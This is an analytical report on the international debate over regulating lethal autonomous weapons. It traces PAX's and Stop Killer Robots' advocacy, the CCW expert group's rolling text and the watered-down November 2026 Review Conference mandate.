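The survey found clear agreement that people must control the use of force to comply with humanitarian law, and growing interest in a treaty. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg submitted a joint paper on features that would make a lethal weapon unacceptable, such as the ability to complete an attack without human intervention or to redefine its own mission. They named a binding instrument and a political declaration as possible responses. Ireland now saw merit in developing a legal instrument as well as a declaration in the short term.

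Supporters and opponents of a treaty also overlapped on some practical points. Belgium warned that longer operations over larger areas made it harder to know when, where and why a weapon would attack. The United Kingdom, which opposed a treaty, listed ways to restrict a machine's freedom, including limits on its targets, its range, the length of its task and the number of attacks before a person must intervene.

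PAX saw a clear trend since 2017, but its three surveys do not measure the same thing. The first used everything governments had said over several years, and the last used one week of meetings. The Holy See and Croatia, both sympathetic to a ban in 2017, made no statement in March 2019, and Sweden's statements were unavailable. The shifts by Belgium and Ireland are better evidence of a trend than the overall comparison, and they lasted. In a working paper for the CCW (2025), Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland joined Brazil and others in declaring themselves ready to move towards negotiations.

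Those who agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" still disagreed a good deal, most obviously in PAX's own country. The Netherlands (2019) told the GGE that "the existing legal framework suffices" as long as weapons remained under meaningful human control. The statement's cover is dated 26 April, but the session ran from 25 to 29 March, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). In the Dutch view, weapons beyond human control were already illegal, and control could be spread among the people who design, test, choose and deploy a weapon. The government preferred a guide to interpreting existing law. It rejected a binding duty of human control as unfeasible while states disagreed about what the concept meant.

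Austria drew the opposite conclusion, saying that only negotiations would settle the open points. PAX also wanted a treaty to set the necessary level of control, so that governments could not each interpret it for themselves. As Kayser and Denk had observed, negotiators often agree on final definitions late. But governments are reluctant to start negotiating when they cannot tell which of their weapons might be affected. Switzerland also warned that a treaty might ban only a narrowly defined "tip of the iceberg" and make the remaining weapons look legitimate.

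### The guiding principles

The GGE's main product in these years was a list of ten "possible guiding principles", agreed in August 2018. In them, the group affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles covered legal reviews of new weapons and the protection of peaceful technology. In 2019 the group added an eleventh, on interaction between humans and machines.

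Kayser and Beck credited the CCW with agreeing on the basics but called the result "worrying" after six years of discussion. The principles did little more than restate existing law. Even the new principle, which PAX considered an improvement, avoided the term "human control", although most states supported the term. Kayser and Beck blamed the consensus rule, which in their view let a few states weaken texts until they no longer reflected what the majority wanted. They said certain states had blocked "human control" from the chair's report. The draft recommendations for November 2019 also had square brackets around the words "and development" in a passage on the "normative and operational framework". PAX feared that without those words the GGE would only continue talking.

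Bulgaria, Germany and Finland viewed the principles more favourably, as material for a political declaration or a practical agreement. The principles gave later negotiators a shared text to build on, but left open when a person has to exercise control, a question that divided Sweden, the Netherlands and PAX.

### Acting without the main military powers

Supporters of the CCW often said it was the right forum because all the main military powers took part. Kayser and Beck asked whether that was still an advantage if those powers prevented any result or reduced it to a "low meaningless standard". They wondered whether willing states would achieve more by working together. They wrote that earlier weapons treaties had created norms that influenced major powers even though those powers had not joined.

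PAX was still pressing for action through the CCW. On 13 November 2019 Frank Slijper told the CCW's annual meeting that it had a "heavy obligation" to prevent an arms race in military AI. PAX again blamed a small number of states for blocking progress, and appealed to European leaders to act on their shared views. The campaign as a whole was more direct about alternatives to the CCW. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, had said in 2018 that it would work for a treaty "through any means possible". In November 2019 the campaign urged states to consider how to advance discussions outside the CCW, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019).

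The United Kingdom had already made the main argument against a treaty among willing states. In March 2019 it argued that a treaty would fail to win over the states best able to exploit the technology, and so "would have no practical effect".

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the obvious test of the British argument. In the 1990s the CCW tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them, so states agreed a ban in a separate process, as Boulanin and colleagues recount. States also agreed the 2008 cluster munition treaty outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but Britain, France and Germany joined the one on cluster munitions and destroyed their stocks. Britain therefore underestimates what a treaty can do among middling military powers, itself included.

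The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have done less to restrain states that never joined them. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

Sweden doubted that autonomous weapons could be compared to landmines and cluster munitions. It told the GGE in 2018 that those weapons had been in use for decades, so governments knew how they were built and could see the injuries they caused. Autonomous weapons had no agreed definition and no comparable record of victims. That made it harder to win support for a ban, though waiting for such a record would defeat the purpose of a preventive treaty.

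Some of PAX's arguments for a treaty depend more than others on which states join. Its ethical objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill would apply to European armies whatever Russia did, and a treaty among willing states could meet that objection for their own forces. PAX also warned of an arms race, and much of that danger would remain if the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty and kept developing the weapons. The treaty's members might then come under pressure to withdraw.

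## 2020 to 2026: stalemate, a draft text and no treaty mandate

The Sixth Review Conference met in December 2021 under pressure to open treaty negotiations. Many states wanted them, but Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and a single objection could block negotiations. The conference gave the GGE ten more days of talks in 2022 and told it to "elaborate" possible measures, but did not commit to a treaty.

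Austria then led an effort in the UN General Assembly, where states vote and no single government can block a result. On 22 December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and the United States voted for it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Neither resolution opened negotiations. The large majorities are weak evidence of support for a treaty, because voting to collect views commits a government to little. By November 2025 the United States had changed its position and voted against a new resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

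In November 2023, the CCW's annual meeting gave the GGE three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". PAX was now lobbying a group chaired by Robert in den Bosch, an ambassador from its own country, the Netherlands. The Dutch government had rejected a binding duty of human control in 2019.

### The rolling text

In den Bosch worked from a single draft, the rolling text, and revised it as delegations commented. It had five numbered boxes, so states could discuss one subject at a time. They could also work on the wording without first deciding whether it would end up in a treaty, a declaration or something else.

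The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a sentence in one box and still withdraw its agreement if it disliked another. Box I characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An opening phrase limiting this characterisation to the scope of the CCW is in square brackets.

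Box III was about human control. According to ThePrint, the draft presented "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a way to make these weapons comply with international humanitarian law. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary with the situation, so an attack on a warship in the open sea might need less than an attack in a city.

### What the campaign said about Box III

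Roos Boer of PAX delivered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' statement on Box III in early September 2025. PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025) dates the statement to 3 September, but the campaign's post quoting it is time-stamped the afternoon of 2 September. On its own page, PAX also asked in its own name for negotiations on a treaty requiring human control over the use of force, and pointed to the consequences of military AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

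The campaign welcomed much of the draft. It approved of the references to predictability and reliability, which concern whether a weapon behaves as its users expect, and to traceability and explainability, which help people reconstruct what the weapon did and why. It also supported ethical as well as legal assessments, and limits on the types of targets and on an operation's duration, area and scale. PAX had accepted similar limits in 2018 as a form of control over existing weapons. The campaign wanted states to keep nearly all these elements as a basis for more detailed negotiations.

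The campaign's main disagreement with the draft was about the purpose of human control. The draft increasingly treated control as a means of complying with international humanitarian law. The campaign agreed that the law requires control, but argued that states should also establish it as a principle in its own right, to make clear what they find "fundamentally ethically unacceptable". Miriam Struyk had made much the same argument for PAX in 2014, when she said that the law sets only a minimum.

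An earlier draft of Box III had included the idea of a general prohibition on using any system without meaningful human control, and the campaign was "disappointed" that it was deleted. Such a prohibition would rule out a machine whose attacks nobody controlled, even if the manufacturer's tests showed that it could distinguish soldiers from civilians as well as a trained soldier does, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin had hoped a machine could. If control is only a means to lawful results, the machine's owner can argue that control is unnecessary because the results are lawful without it.

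The campaign was "deeply concerned" about a new clause that would limit "real-time machine learning" in the functions that select and engage targets. A weapon that learns in real time keeps changing its behaviour during use, so it may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it and lawyers reviewed it. The campaign said that merely limiting such learning would not stop people from losing understanding and control of the system. It did not propose other wording, but its objection suggests that it wanted states to rule out such learning altogether.

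Finally, the campaign called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as part of a wider treaty. Such a ban would cover a sentry robot that fired at people without a soldier's decision, but not Sweden's anti-ship missile. Ships and tanks usually have crews, so the ban would presumably depend on what a weapon's sensors are meant to detect rather than on who might die in the attack. This demand went further than PAX's own request on the same page.

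### March 2026: more supporters and a dispute over "human control"

Boer returned to Geneva for the GGE session of 2 to 6 March 2026, this time speaking for PAX itself. In PAX's *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death?*, Boer called for "an international ban on autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control" and said the US debate showed how necessary international agreements were.

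That debate concerned Anthropic, an American AI company that had refused to let its models be used in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The US government blacklisted the company, and its competitor OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. PAX used the case to show why governments should not leave the rules to companies and a defence secretary. Better technology could resolve Amodei's concern about reliability, but PAX wanted the discussion to focus on ethics and law.

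In the GGE, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This wording describes the attitude of the person using the weapon, so a commander could meet the standard and still be unable to influence the attack after launch. Many delegations considered the phrase too weak to protect civilians.

Some delegations opposed the term "human control" because it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets new challenges, and the ICRC wanted the text to add specific measures as well as restate the law. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegates deleted paragraph after paragraph until they could agree on what was left. According to Varella, some of the bargaining took place in two evening consultations without civil society, so PAX could not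 follow all of it.

Support for negotiations grew sharply that week. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the March session, a group of African states and others had joined them, bringing the total to more than 70. Human Rights Watch counted 76 by September 2026, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Under Article 8, a majority of the convention's 128 parties, or 65, can call a negotiating conference, so the 70 were enough if they all agreed to use that procedure.

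Stop Killer Robots counted a larger group, 130 countries, in favour of a legally binding instrument in August 2026. But a government can support a treaty in principle without being ready to negotiate on a particular draft, so the total of 76 is the better measure of readiness to negotiate. Most of the growth in that total came in one week in March, and the 76 countries did not include the United States or Russia, whose consent the CCW needed.

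UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to agree a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In den Bosch, the chair, had already said in March that they would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported.

### The text of September 2026

The GGE's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that opposition from the US and Russia put an agreement in doubt, but the group did adopt its report by consensus. When presenting the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee, In den Bosch dated the adoption to Friday 4 September (UN transcript, 2026), although the meeting lasted into the early hours of Saturday.

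The Dutch government welcomed a breakthrough. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) described the document as non-binding but reported that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than a decade. Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, called the document "significantly watered down".

States kept part of what the campaign had welcomed a year earlier. The final text characterises the weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. The United States had refused the term "human control" in March, so its inclusion was a gain for the majority.

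The campaign lost most of its other points. States removed the references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some participants had already complained early in 2026 that agreed language on three of these four qualities was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The campaign had asked for human control to serve more than legal compliance, but states narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law alone. This removed human rights law, which also applies outside armed conflict.

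Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law are also weaker than a general prohibition on systems without human control, because they could still allow the machine in the example above, whose owner says it obeys the law unaided. States also deleted references to design and development, which makes it easier to read the text as dealing only with use. PAX had wanted to stop development since *Deadly Decisions* in 2014.

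The proposed ban on weapons that target people made no visible progress. A few weeks before the session, Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not addressed the issue. Human Rights Watch's account does not list such a ban among the report's positive elements or mention the machine-learning clause.

Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the changes. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a similar account from the Washington Post, which cited documents it had seen and three sources familiar with the negotiations. Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. That is reasonable if negotiators can restore what the experts cut, but under the consensus rule the same two governments could refuse again.

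### The Seventh Review Conference

At the Review Conference of 16 to 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. They wanted a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The ICRC also asked for binding rules within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported the call.

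Løvold, whose newsletter the advocacy group Lex International publishes, describes a slower proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed this proposal early in the week, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to the headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

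Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers, an issue that divided states differently from the treaty. Løvold reported that the United States and the United Kingdom had both objected to Russia's terms the previous week, so Russia lacked US support on procedure. Delegates met informally to get around the blocked agenda, but Russia kept observers out, according to Stanciuc, and campaigners could not attend the decisive talks.

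Russia and the United States both resisted binding rules. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed their resistance to a wish for "a freer hand" to develop high-tech weapons. Neither government gave that explanation, but it fits American policy, since the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

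According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Both countries had changed their positions since 2018, when they proposed a political declaration, but neither was pressing for the treaty that PAX wanted.

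The wording became weaker in stages, which Løvold reconstructed:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
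| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Delegates also argued over whether the new rules should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add to it only "where necessary". A text limited in that way could have been legally binding but changed very little.

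The majority had already given up its main demand by the time Russia refused the word "negotiate", which was the focus of much of the coverage. The 2 a.m. version no longer required the instrument to be binding. Treaty supporters had made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States, but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

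### Two readings of the mandate

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. According to Stanciuc, states will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and government experts must deliver their report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, said it showed that multilateral diplomacy could still "deliver concrete results", according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law found it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

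The wording gives the optimists some support because it commits states to work on an instrument itself by a fixed date, which the mandates of 2021 and 2023 did not do.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", ABC News reported. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Løvold argued that the decision gave Russia and the United States a veto over any later move towards binding rules in the CCW. They would also have had that veto under a negotiating mandate, because states would still have had to adopt the protocol by consensus. But the majority lost the advance commitment to a legally binding result that a negotiating mandate would have included. Without it, governments can spend the two years arguing about the instrument's status, as they did in Geneva. The campaign's description is therefore the more accurate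 one for anyone who wants a treaty.

Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026) also brought the campaign's reaction to Dutch readers, quoting Van Rooijen but not mentioning PAX. A search of Dutch and English news found no separate PAX reaction to the outcome, so the phrase "watered-down mandate" can be attributed only to the campaign. In March, PAX had demanded that states begin treaty negotiations "as soon as possible", but the conference did not agree to that.
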